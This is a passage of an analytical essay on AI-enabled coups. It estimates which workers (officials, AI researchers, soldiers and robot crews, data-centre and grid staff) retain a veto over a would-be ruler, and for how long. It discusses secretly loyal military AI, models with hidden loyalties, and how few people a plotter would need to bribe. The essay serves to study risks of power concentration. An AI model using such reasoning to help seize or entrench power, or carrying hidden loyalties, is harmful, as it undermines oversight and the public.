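Some people expect physical automation to follow soon after mental automation, because "all remote work" includes steering robots. A person wearing a headset can already steer a robot from another city, so an AI that could do all remote work could do this at least as well. It could also do the desk work of robotics, such as designing joints, writing control software and running simulations. On this argument, once AI has taken over all office work, the remaining constraint on automating physical work is a shortage of robots.

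The argument is nearly true by definition, and that is its weakness. An AI that could do 95% of remote work would transform the economy, but the other 5% might well include steering a robot through a cramped repair. Even a perfect operator is limited by the robot's body, and it is disputed whether today's robot hands are good enough. Yamakawa gives another reason for delay. Faster computers speed up research on learning software, but they don't make physical experiments finish sooner.

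The argument matters most for a veto held by few people. If a data centre could run with 20 robots and they were already there, an AI that learned to steer them would end the technicians' leverage almost at once. A grid with thousands of line workers spread across a country would need thousands of robots and a way to get them up the poles. The same advance in AI could therefore remove the technicians' veto years before the line workers', even if the two jobs were equally hard for a machine to learn.

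### Officials and analysts

If AI automates mental work first, the people who do it will also be the first to lose their leverage over a ruler. Officials can obstruct him by not processing his orders, and analysts by not telling him what his opponents are doing. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, and some of them read people's letters, which AI can already do. A ruler who controls a ministry's computers could automate much of this work without robots, and it could take only days if he had prepared the systems in advance.

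Task lists also leave out officials' legal authority. An AI can draft a judgment or a budget, but soldiers, banks and foreign governments may act on it only if a judge or a minister has signed it. That gives a few officials leverage during the seizing phase, even if AI could do all their paperwork. Their leverage is fragile, because if AI does everything except sign, the ruler may be able to replace them with loyalists who have no idea how the ministry works. A mass resignation would then no longer deprive a department of the expertise it needs, and the ruler would only have to replace the person who signs.

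### The people who build the AI

AI researchers are probably automating their own jobs faster than anyone else's. Anthropic's figures, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), show that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.

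The companies produced these numbers themselves, and they have products to sell. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The numbers also don't measure what would happen in a walkout. OpenAI's ratio means that AI supplies about 85% of the workdays, but if most of that work needs a person to set it up and notice when it has gone wrong, removing the people could reduce output by far more than 15%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. But it also cites cases where AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, so researchers may not be needed for their judgement for long.

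A strike by AI researchers would be weak even if nobody could replace them, because a trained model keeps working without the people who trained it. The ruler would lose improvements and some repairs, but that might not hurt him for months, and in the meantime the existing model could help find or train substitutes. The researchers' refusal matters most before the seizure, when someone still has to build a model that is loyal to one person, or at least agree not to inspect it closely.

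This leaves the few people who approve training runs, check models for hidden loyalties and control access to them. Their leverage comes from being able to withhold approval, and it can outlast their usefulness as researchers. If a release needs four approvals out of five, any two people can block it. But five people are easy to bribe, threaten or dismiss, and the rule offers no protection if the head of the company can change it alone. Forethought's concern about exclusive access is partly about such a person. A would-be ruler who already runs the company may be one of the five and employ the other four.

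## Soldiers, police and the crews behind their machines

The war in Ukraine is a better guide than any exposure score to how much of an enforcer's work machines can do, because the Ukrainian army is short of soldiers and uses robots in their place wherever it can. Its small wheeled or tracked ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. A ruler needs supplies too, but whether he can do without soldiers and police depends on what armed robots can do.

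### Watching, striking and holding a position

Watching is the easiest enforcement task to hand over to machines. Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026) describes gun turrets that sweep a sector on their own, track anything that moves or gives off heat, and alert an operator, who can cover three or four sectors from a shelter. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so a hundred posts would take 420 guards. If each operator covered four posts, 105 operators would be enough, though someone would also have to service the turrets.

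Machines are also good at attacking from a distance. NC13, a Ukrainian unit that uses ground robots only for armed missions, carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations in nine months. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said that destroying a dugout takes up to eight soldiers, and that his unit sent two robots loaded with explosives instead (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). NC13 claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but this counts everyone it would otherwise have sent on its missions, many of whom would presumably have survived.

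In 2025, one of the unit's robots held a front-line position for 45 days with a machine gun and no soldiers beside it. It needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Some Ukrainian officers think people read too much into this case. Lev Pashko, chief of staff of the Azov brigade, objected that an effective unit has to be active (RazomUA, *A robot doesn't bleed*). Still, machines clearly let a few people hold a lot of ground. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front (Livingstone, 2026, *‘We don’t have infantry’*).

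These results would only partly carry over to a capital city. At the front, soldiers can treat almost anything that moves as an enemy, whereas a robot outside a ministry would have to tell an opponent from a clerk on the way to work. On the other hand, Russian drones destroy most of Ukraine's ground robots, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, and a crowd of civilians wouldn't have drones like these.

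Nearly all of these robots run by remote control. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reported in November 2026, as a world first, that one had driven almost 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator stepping in. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand. Firing may be closer to autonomy than driving. Ukrainska Pravda reports that a human controls firing to avoid hitting friendly troops, but it also quotes Zinkevych describing a grenade-launcher turret that engages infantry by itself within an area the operator has marked out. Human control of firing is therefore partly a choice, and a ruler who cared less about whom his turrets hit might let them fire on their own.

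### Searching, arresting and facing a crowd

Ground robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench the way infantry can, according to Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. Kirichenko notes that when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers have to go in and clear it. Police searching a block of flats for one dissident have much the same job, though they usually want to capture him alive.

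At least two soldiers have surrendered to NC13's robots, and in April 2026 President Zelensky announced that unmanned systems alone had captured an enemy position, as Newsit's *Ουκρανία* (2026) reports. But a soldier who surrenders cooperates by walking out with his hands up. When someone resists arrest, people still have to hold him, search him and put him in a car. In a prison, cameras can watch a corridor and locks can work remotely, but somebody still has to separate two prisoners who are fighting or carry out one who has collapsed.

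Police in other countries use their machines mostly for watching. Some American forces send a remotely piloted drone to an emergency call ahead of the patrol car and leave any arrest to officers. An officer accompanied the wheeled patrol robot that New York's police tried out in a Times Square subway station in 2023, and officers walked beside the ball-shaped robot that joined patrols in the Chinese city of Wenzhou in 2024. But in 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot that they had steered to him.

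Crowds are probably the hardest for machines to handle, because an armed robot has few options between standing still and shooting. A line of police can push people back or drag a few away. A ruler willing to order a massacre might not care about these milder options, but a massacre could turn his own supporters against him.

Andrii Biletskyi, whose Third Army Corps includes NC13, told Reuters that he wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026. His longer-term forecasts vary. In Novyny.LIVE's *Замена пехоты на роботов* he says robots could replace up to half of the infantry, and rules out replacing all of it. CursDeGuvernare's *Roboți pe front* (2026) gives his figure as 80%, with a human elite left to do what robots can't. He leads the corps that is furthest ahead with these machines, so he knows them well and has reason to promote them. Even if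 he is right about the 80%, people would probably still do a lot of searching and arresting, which a police state does every day.

### The 212 people behind one drone patrol

Machines that replace soldiers still need human crews. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the people needed to keep a military drone over one area for 24 hours, using four aircraft, and its figures for each role add up to 212.

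| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video analysis | 30 |
| Weapons tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordination | 10 |
| Total | 212 |

Other counts differ, probably because they include different jobs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people for each patrol by the American Predator and Reaper drones, and about 260 for the high-flying Global Hawk, including some 160 who analyse images. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, counts more than 30 Air Force career fields that support the patrols, including weather forecasters.

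AI could shrink these crews considerably. If software took over everything on The Guardian's list except maintenance, 77 of the 212 people would remain. Software that read the Global Hawk's images could replace more than half of its crew. Much of the remaining work is hard to automate because it is physical and happens wherever the aircraft is. Niles reports in *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* that James Slife, a general in charge of US Air Force special operations, complained that the Reaper needs one ground crew for take-offs and landings and another to run a mobile air conditioner that cools its electronics.

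A ruler who automated the desk work would therefore depend mainly on mechanics. This might suit him, because pilots and analysts can see whom a drone is following, while the mechanics who repair it may not learn what it was used for until much later.

### What a ground robot needs

Ground robots are much simpler, but they also take more people than the videos suggest. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows a single supply run. The robot had arrived unready for combat, so technicians first had to solder on extra communications equipment and program it. Mechanics then loaded it onto a trailer, and a pickup took it towards the front. Soldiers stacked it with ammunition and water, and an operator dozens of kilometres away steered it onward at about eight kilometres an hour. If a robot gets stuck or its battery dies, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres to recover it, according to Frontliner's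 *Supply shortages and drone threats*. Modern War Institute reports that Ukrainian brigades also put a workshop of 10 to 12 people in each battalion of unmanned systems.

The operator in *Robotic warfare* compares the robot with a crew of two soldiers in an armoured vehicle. The robot may not save any labour on such a run, but it keeps people off the most dangerous stretch of road, which is what the Ukrainians mainly want. A coup plotter, by contrast, worries that anyone in the chain might refuse or talk. Ukraine's experience is therefore better evidence that robots can keep people out of danger than that an army can do without people.

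Using more robots at once doesn't necessarily mean fewer people for each one. According to a Russian channel, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots into a single attack near Lyman in the autumn of 2026, and the Russians repelled it. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) couldn't confirm the number or the outcome, but points out that using dozens of machines in one action takes more communication and coordination.

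### Why a tenth of an army might be enough

A coup may not need many machines, because most soldiers in a coup never fight. In *Seizing power*, Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, and concluded that a coup is a coordination game, which he defines as one where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Soldiers don't want to kill their countrymen or be on the losing side, so each tries to guess which side the others will take. Plotters therefore try to seize the broadcaster and announce that they have already won. Coups by senior generals succeed more often because a general can more easily convince other officers that the outcome is settled.

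A toy model shows why an officer's opinions might matter so little. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs him L, and that backing a coup he dislikes costs him d in conscience. If he thinks the coup has a chance p of succeeding, backing it costs him (1 − p)L + d on average, while opposing it costs him pL. He backs it when

p > 1/2 + d/(2L)

If L is 10 and d is 2, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of succeeding, even though he would rather it failed.

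In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) finds this account useful but thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that the troops would never follow the plotters while he was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior officers leaned towards the rebels until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt. In the toy model, d is at least as large as L in these cases, so no chance of success is high enough. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

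Davidson draws on Singh in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* to argue that if a tenth of the army occupies the important buildings and nobody speaks up, the rest may go along. Most of them may prefer the old government without knowing that the others do too. He applies the same reasoning to military AI, and thinks a secretly loyal 10% of systems would be enough for a coup if the other 90% "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis.

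If he is right, programming military robots to stand down whenever it's unclear who lawfully commands them is risky, even though it seems safe. Those robots wouldn't join a coup, but they wouldn't resist one either, which is all a plotter needs from them if he already has a loyal tenth of the forces. To limit the share a plotter could control, Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

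Plotters would also worry less about disobedience on their own side if they had machines that reliably followed orders. Orbach recounts that the Soviet plotters of August 1991 had more force than Boris Yeltsin, but called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their troops would disobey. They might have attacked if they'd had a few hundred such robots.

The 10% figure is a guess, however, and the seizure would work only if the other 90% stayed put. In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied a major television station, as they should have under Singh's theory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Today's robots would be bad at handling such crowds, and although they could surround a ministry, they couldn't search it. So plotters would still need some people for the seizure, though perhaps far fewer than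 before. They would need many more to hold power, because arrests and patrols go on for months, which gives people time to discover that their neighbours also dislike the ruler.

### Would a ruler who needs fewer workers need fewer guards?

A ruler needs enforcers partly because he needs workers. The people who run his power stations have to come inside, so somebody has to check them at the gate, watch them and arrest the ones who organise. If machines ran the power stations, he could lock everyone out instead.

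If the imaginary site with 200 workers needs one guard post for every ten workers, it needs 20 posts. If it needs only six posts along the fence once it is automated, then at 4.2 people per post, the guard force falls from 84 to about 25.

Machines are also better suited to keeping people out of a place than to keeping them at work. Armed turrets at the front already provide the surveillance and threat of force needed to guard a fence, but keeping people at work takes searches and arrests, which robots do badly. So a ruler who automates his power stations needs fewer guards, and the remaining guards' jobs are easier to automate. If this is right, workers and enforcers could lose their leverage together, and a ruler could do without most of his police before he had automated all police work.

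But people who lose their jobs still need food and somewhere to live, and the ruler has given up one of his easiest means of control, since workers who fear losing their wages have a reason to keep quiet. Unemployed people have less to lose and more time to organise, so the ruler may have to move guards from the power station to the suburbs.

The ruler can't fence everything off, because power lines, roads and water pipes run through places where people live. His remaining mechanics and officials also have to live somewhere, as do their relatives, many of whom will be among the people he has excluded.

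The transition could be the worst part for him, because he would have to dismiss people while he still had few robots. He might therefore need more enforcers for several years before he needed fewer. So the argument is most convincing for a ruler who has reached the renewing phase, already has machines for most of the vital work, and is willing to neglect everyone else. It is much weaker in the first months, or for a ruler who also wants taxes and recruits from his population.

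### How long could the ruler manage without them?

If soldiers and police refuse orders while a crowd is outside the palace, the buffer time may be only hours. But an army can keep functioning after losing many soldiers if they leave one at a time. Livingstone reports that Ukrainian front-line units often operate at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some at 30%, while roughly 200,000 soldiers are absent without leave. The front has held, partly because machines fill the gaps. The minimum crew for enforcement is therefore well below the official size of the force, at least for defending a line.

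How quickly a ruler can replace soldiers who refuse orders depends mostly on whether he has another unit he trusts. If he does, that unit can take over within hours or days, whereas training new police officers takes months. Soldiers are therefore easier to replace than many less powerful workers, and they can stop the ruler only if enough of them refuse before a loyal unit arrives. This has happened in several past uprisings.

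How long a ruler could manage without the crews behind the machines varies more. The robot that held a position for 45 days would have been in trouble after two days without anyone to service and reload it. A jammed round can disable its gun until a person clears it, Ukrainska Pravda reports, though engineers have begun to fit remote reloading systems. Crews also inspect these robots after every mission because vibration loosens bolts and damages electronics.

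Mechanics who do larger repairs would take longer to miss. Modern War Institute warns that without workshops near the front, robots become disposable and units quickly run out of them. A rough estimate of the buffer is

buffer = robots in stock × missions each can do before a repair ÷ missions per day

If the ruler has 100 robots that each last five missions, and he runs 20 missions a day (all invented figures), he will run out in 25 days. That is long enough for a sudden coup but not for holding power. More robots would help, but he might not be able to get them. Newsit reports that Ukraine planned to field 25,000 in the first half of 2026, yet in May a soldier told LB.ua (2026) that his unit had gone four to five months without any and had used up everything it had. Robots standing outside a ministry would last far longer than robots driving through minefields, so the ruler could have much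 more time than the war in Ukraine suggests.

If a ruler had enough ground robots for four battalions, Ukrainian-style workshops to maintain them would employ at most 48 people. A group that small would be cheap to bribe, but its members could also easily agree to stop work. Large drones need more mechanics, though fewer than official staffing levels suggest. Airman Magazine's *Insatiable Demand* reports that the US Air Force was still flying its Predators and Reapers with only 46% of its posts filled for experienced crew chiefs, who look after the aircraft on the ground.

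A ruler could probably replace the people who repair small robots within weeks or months. *Master Technician, UGV Repair*, a job advertisement from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, is open to applicants from the age of 18 and lists repair experience as an advantage. Operators also learn largely on the job, and some learn slowly. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* quotes a soldier who has seen crews drive the same supply route for half a year, as if inviting Russian drones to attack.

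Replacing the crews of large drones would take much longer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Don't Fear the Reaper*, the US Air Force was training about 190 new drone pilots a year around 2015, when it needed 300, because it couldn't spare experienced pilots from missions to teach. In a walkout, the ruler would have an even worse shortage of instructors, because they would be among those who left.

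## Data-centre technicians and power-grid workers

A ruler who hands guard duty and paperwork to AI still needs somewhere to run it, usually a data centre. A data centre is a building full of servers, most of which hold eight GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's calculations. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) lists the people who work there: technicians, facilities engineers who repair the electrical, mechanical and cooling systems, security teams, and logistics staff who order parts and receive shipments.

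Much of the technicians' work is simple, but somebody has to be in the room to do it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, mention unplugging a transceiver, the small plug that joins a server to a fibre-optic cable, and plugging it back in, or cleaning dust off the fibre.

### How many people work there

Published staffing figures vary widely. OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas was to employ "at least" 57 full-time staff, according to documents that Bloomberg saw and Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s $100 Billion Stargate Data Center in Texas* describes. Pitcock, a senior vice president at Oracle, a Stargate partner, expects more than 1,000 people at a typical site and nearly 8,000 across four states. The Australian Computer Society's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* gives 1,000 permanent jobs for Meta's Hyperion site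 in Louisiana and 1,400 for a planned site in Queensland. It also cites an analysis that puts most AI data centres at between 15 and 300 jobs.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the jobs were counted. The 57 is a lower bound, while Oracle is trying to persuade towns that want jobs, and its figure may include contractors. Neither number is the smallest crew that could run the site. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people, so a staff of 57 could fill 13 such posts for the entire site.

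The largest data-centre projects need up to 4,000 construction workers at their peak and then keep a few hundred permanent employees, according to Quartz (2026). Pitcock says more than 8,000 people have worked on Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. Fortune's *Inside today's AI data centers* (2026) points out that owners have to refit existing buildings for newer AI equipment, which regularly creates short-term jobs. A ruler would therefore need builders again in the renewing phase, but these workers would be badly placed to resist him. Quartz cites research on boomtowns in the American West where construction turnover reached 100% to 200% a year, so employers there were already replacing the equivalent of their whole workforce at least annually.

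### Restarting a job and replacing a part

When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta reported that it needed significant manual intervention only three times, because software handled the other failures.

A training job spreads one calculation over all of its GPUs, so a single failed server can stop the whole job. Software can then restart the job on the same server or move it to a spare one. A technician only has to deal with the broken server, which can often wait until the following week.

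*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes failures after which the same hardware works again from failures that need a reset, a repair or a new part. It reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, while a study of a 256-GPU cluster found that restarting the software could fix 73%. These figures are too far apart to be much use for planning, but they show that counting interruptions overstates the need for physical repairs. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), an account of running language models on second-hand hardware, records 58 incidents among 128 GPUs in a year, only eight of which required a replacement part.

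Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report newer figures from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them related to hardware. The rate for the Llama 3 run was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs to a server, so Meta's clusters seem to have become more reliable. However, the larger number of servers in bigger jobs cancels out this gain. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as the rate of 2.3 would imply. Either servers fail more often in bigger jobs or the two figures count different things. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size.

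Salpekar and colleagues address this with more software. It lets the rest of the cluster carry on while the affected part restarts, which cuts the stall from ten minutes to three. They also built a tool that identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures they caused deliberately.

Finding out why a server has failed is much harder. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes repairs to network cards at Meta, where automated diagnosis identified the true cause 49% of the time for Meta's own card and 31% for a supplier's. When technicians tried unplugging the card and plugging it back in, that fixed the problem 63% of the time for Meta's card and 39% for the supplier's. With Meta's full staff at work, repairs took an average of five days for Meta's card and eight for the supplier's. A two-day strike by technicians would have little effect on a company that routinely waits a week for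 a repair.

### How long would the servers last?

If the technicians left and nobody replaced failed parts, a data centre would lose servers every month. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. The Meta figures imply a similar rate. If every hardware-related interruption permanently disabled a server, Meta would lose about 54 of every 1,000 servers (2.3 × 0.78 × 30), or 5.4%, each month. The true figure would be lower because some of those servers would work again after a restart.

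If a share f of the remaining servers fails each month, the share s still working after t months is (1 − f)ᵗ, so the time until only s is left is

t = ln(s) / ln(1 − f)

| Share of servers the ruler needs | Buffer at 2% a month | Buffer at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 34 months | 14 months |
| 20% | 80 months | 31 months |

A ruler who wanted AI for surveillance and administration could probably accept the lower rows. He doesn't need to train new models, and a model that is merely answering requests can run as many separate copies, each on a few servers, so one failure takes out one copy. (How long the chips themselves last without new ones is a separate matter, which depends on the chip plants.)

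Project Natick is the nearest thing to a data centre whose staff have all left. In June 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it there for two years. According to Teague and colleagues, less than 1% of the servers failed, one-eighth of the rate in a Microsoft control group on land. The Microsoft team suspected this was because the capsule was filled with nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and because there were no people to bump into things. If they're right about the people, a walkout would itself prevent a few failures.

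But Natick had no GPUs, and it drew 240 kilowatts, about as much as two of today's densest AI racks. Its failed servers stayed offline until a ship raised the capsule. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. Teague and colleagues note that many people blamed the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware, and they think training a frontier model underwater would take either very difficult repairs or a huge number of spare connections, mainly because optical links fail often and dry nitrogen doesn't help with those failures.

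The figures in the table also hold only if the building keeps working. Cooling accounted for only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, probably because the facilities engineers were doing their jobs. Servers fail one at a time, whereas a failed pump or a tripped electrical panel can affect a whole hall, and the spare pump covers only the first failure. A data centre may therefore run for a much shorter time without its plumbers and electricians than without the people who handle the computers. In the table at the end, I estimate weeks to a few months for the plumbers and electricians, with low confidence.

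### What the maintenance robots do

Robots already do some of the work in data centres, but mostly the parts that don't involve touching a server's insides.

| Task | Where | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving server racks, tracking inventory | Meta | In use at several sites |
| Patrolling for heat, leaks and intruders | Novva and a few others | In use, alongside staff |
| Swapping network cables | Meta | Supervised trials since June 2025 |
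| Restarting servers, reseating parts | Meta | Trials |
| Replacing transceivers among dense cables | Microsoft | Research |

The Meta entries come from TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers. The two cabling robots in Altoona, Iowa, are still slower than people and work under supervision. Even the machines in regular use have trouble with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green light from a red one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the field has had many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution."

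Microsoft's researchers have got further with the delicate job of handling connectors and cables. The company's data-centre robotics team, *CRAFT*, describes on its web page a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch from Nvidia's GB200 system, and another that parts tangled cables with a tool like a chopstick. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the cabling for Nvidia's newer GB300. Both reports can be true, because replacing the connectors on one switch is much easier than wiring up a whole system.

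A Meta worker told WIRED that a good cable-swapping robot could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Keeping ten technicians on shift at all times would take a staff of 42, and an 80% cut would reduce that to eight or nine. They might still be indispensable, because they would do the jobs the robot can't, but bribing so few people would be cheap.

Guards are less likely to lose their jobs to robot dogs. In *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, Jacobs quotes a manufacturer who says his machines extend guards' reach and don't replace them.

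### Control rooms and power stations

Most data centres keep enough diesel on site to run for a day or two without the grid. After that they need the people who supply electricity. In the United States, roughly 10,000 people direct power from control rooms, 35,000 operate power stations, and 120,000 build and repair lines, according to recent Bureau of Labor Statistics counts.

Control-room operators keep electricity supply equal to demand. Computers make the finest adjustments, sending power stations new settings every few seconds. Operators decide which lines can go out of service for repair, respond when something large fails, and restore the grid after a blackout. In North America, operators of the high-voltage grid must pass a certification exam, and they usually train for a year or more before working a desk alone.

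Experience during the pandemic suggests that a grid needs few workers. In the spring of 2020, a few dozen volunteers lived at the New York State grid operator's two control centres for weeks to avoid catching Covid-19. They ran the high-voltage system for about 20 million residents, although local utilities had control rooms of their own. A crew this small has strong bargaining power, but a ruler could also confine its members to their workplace, as New York's operator did with its volunteers' consent.

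Nobody knows how long a large grid would run without operators in the control room. On a mild day, the automatic controls might manage for hours or even days, until a big power station tripped and someone had to decide what to do. RTE, the French grid operator, has held competitions since 2019 in which AI agents run simulated networks, and some of the agents do it well. But a ruler who relied on such an agent during a walkout would be testing it on the grid that supplies the whole country.

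Power stations vary widely in how many staff they need. Companies run many hydroelectric dams and wind farms remotely, and a modern gas plant needs only two or three dozen people. A nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800. American rules require at least four licensed operators on every shift for one running reactor, which comes to 17 people before allowing for holidays or sickness. Training an operator takes about 18 months to two years, and each licence covers only a particular plant, so the ruler couldn't simply bring in operators from elsewhere. He could ignore the licensing rules, but untrained people would then be running the reactor, and he might shut it down rather than take that risk.

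If he did shut it down, other stations might make up the difference, though perhaps not on the coldest evening of the year.

### Line crews and storm seasons

Repairing power lines is physical work, spread over a whole country and often done in bad weather, and a line worker's apprenticeship takes three to four years. After a storm, a grid can need thousands of these workers at once. When Hurricane Irma hit in 2017, Florida Power & Light restored electricity to 4.4 million customers in ten days, using about 28,000 workers, most of them from other companies. In Puerto Rico, which Hurricane Maria hit two weeks later, the last customers waited nearly a year. The island's utility was slow to ask mainland companies for help, but its grid was also in worse condition and crews had to bring their equipment by sea, so the difference wasn't only due to labour.

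In calm weather, line crews would take much longer to miss. An average American customer loses power about once a year, leaving out major storms. Suppose that these faults struck at random and that nobody ever repaired one. The share of customers still connected after t months would be

share = e^(−t/12)

which is 92% after one month, 78% after three, and 61% after six. This is pessimistic in one respect, because automatic switches can often cut off the damaged section and send power round it. It's optimistic in another, because it leaves out the storms.

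Most of these faults occur on the small local lines that serve homes and shops. A large data centre usually connects to the high-voltage network, which has fewer faults and often provides a second route. A strike by line workers would therefore affect the public long before it affected the ruler's computers. He could also assign any remaining crews to the lines he cared about. If only 2% of America's line workers stayed, he would still have 2,400 of them. That would be far too few after a hurricane, but might be plenty to maintain the lines to government buildings, barracks and data centres.

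Machines help most with finding damage. Utilities routinely send drones along power lines, which saves crews a lot of walking. Robots that make repairs are less common. Hydro-Québec's LineScout crawls along live high-voltage lines and can do small jobs such as tightening bolts, and Chinese utilities use truck-mounted robots to connect live wires, with a crew to set them up. In 2024, West Japan Railway began using a large two-armed robot on its overhead lines. A worker steers it from a cab, using a headset. Like Ukraine's supply robots, these machines mainly keep people out of danger. None of them can drive to a fallen pole, clear away the tree and put up a new pole.

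### Can a data centre make its own electricity?

Some data-centre operators already bypass the grid for at least part of their power. In 2024, xAI began running its Memphis data centre partly on trailer-mounted gas turbines because it couldn't get enough grid power quickly. A partly submerged data centre off Shanghai gets more than 95% of its electricity from an offshore wind farm, according to Teague and colleagues, though it was using only 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

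Generating power on site would free a ruler from relying on line crews and grid control-room staff to keep the computers running. He would depend instead on a few dozen plant operators and technicians, and on whoever delivers the fuel. A gas-fired site stores hardly any gas, so if pipeline staff stopped work, it may be able to run only until its diesel ran out.

Turbines also need specialists. Local mechanics can do the small jobs that come up every few weeks, such as changing filters and replacing sensors. A major inspection is due after about 25,000 hours, just under three years of continuous running, and the manufacturer often sends its own staff to do it. For many countries those specialists are foreigners, beyond the reach of the ruler's police. He can delay the problem by buying spare turbines, or by running a worn one past its inspection date and risking a breakdown.

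Scale is another difficulty. ACS reports that the planned Queensland site will need new generation equivalent to a quarter of the state's power. A ruler who wanted to generate that much power off the grid would have to build and staff several large power stations, which is a job for the renewing phase. His own turbines also would not power the barracks, water pumps and telephone exchanges that still use the public grid.

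### Buffer, crew and replacement compared

The figures below are rough estimates. The buffer times are for normal weather with no major accident, and the replacement figures are for a ruler who has to train people from scratch.

| Group | Buffer time | Minimum crew | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technicians | 4 to 34 months, if 50% to 80% of servers are enough | Tens per site | About 3 months |
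| Data-centre cooling and electrical staff | Weeks to a few months | Tens per site | Months |
| Grid control-room operators | Hours to days | A few dozen for a large state, plus local control rooms | A year or more |
| Gas-plant staff | Hours to days | Under 30 per plant | A year or more |
| Nuclear operators | None, if the plant obeys the rules | 17 licensed staff per reactor, plus support | 18 months to 2 years |
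| Line crews | Months in calm weather, days after a storm | A few per cent, for priority lines only | 3 to 4 years |
| Turbine specialists | Up to 3 years | A small visiting team | Years, or a foreign supplier |

The three-month training estimate for data-centre technicians is based on a 12-week course at Saint Martin's University that Pitcock mentions. That's probably too short to learn to fix the harder faults, but the ruler has a buffer of at least four months, so he could train a new crew before he ran short of servers. These technicians therefore have no veto unless the cooling and electrical staff leave with them.

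Line crews take the longest to train, but they could stop the ruler only if a storm damaged the lines while they were refusing to work, or if anger over blackouts in the cities turned his supporters against him. Control-room operators have the most leverage in theory, because he could need them within hours and training their replacements would take a year. But retired operators, instructors and utility engineers already know the work, and to run a grid the size of New York's he would need only a few dozen who were willing or frightened enough to do it.

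## Chip-plant and chip-equipment engineers

Technicians can replace dead AI chips only while someone still makes new ones. Chip factories, called fabs, run day and night with hardly anyone touching the product, but a leading fab still employs about 2,000 people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in 2024 that its first three fabs in Arizona would directly employ about 6,000.

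### From quartz to a working chip

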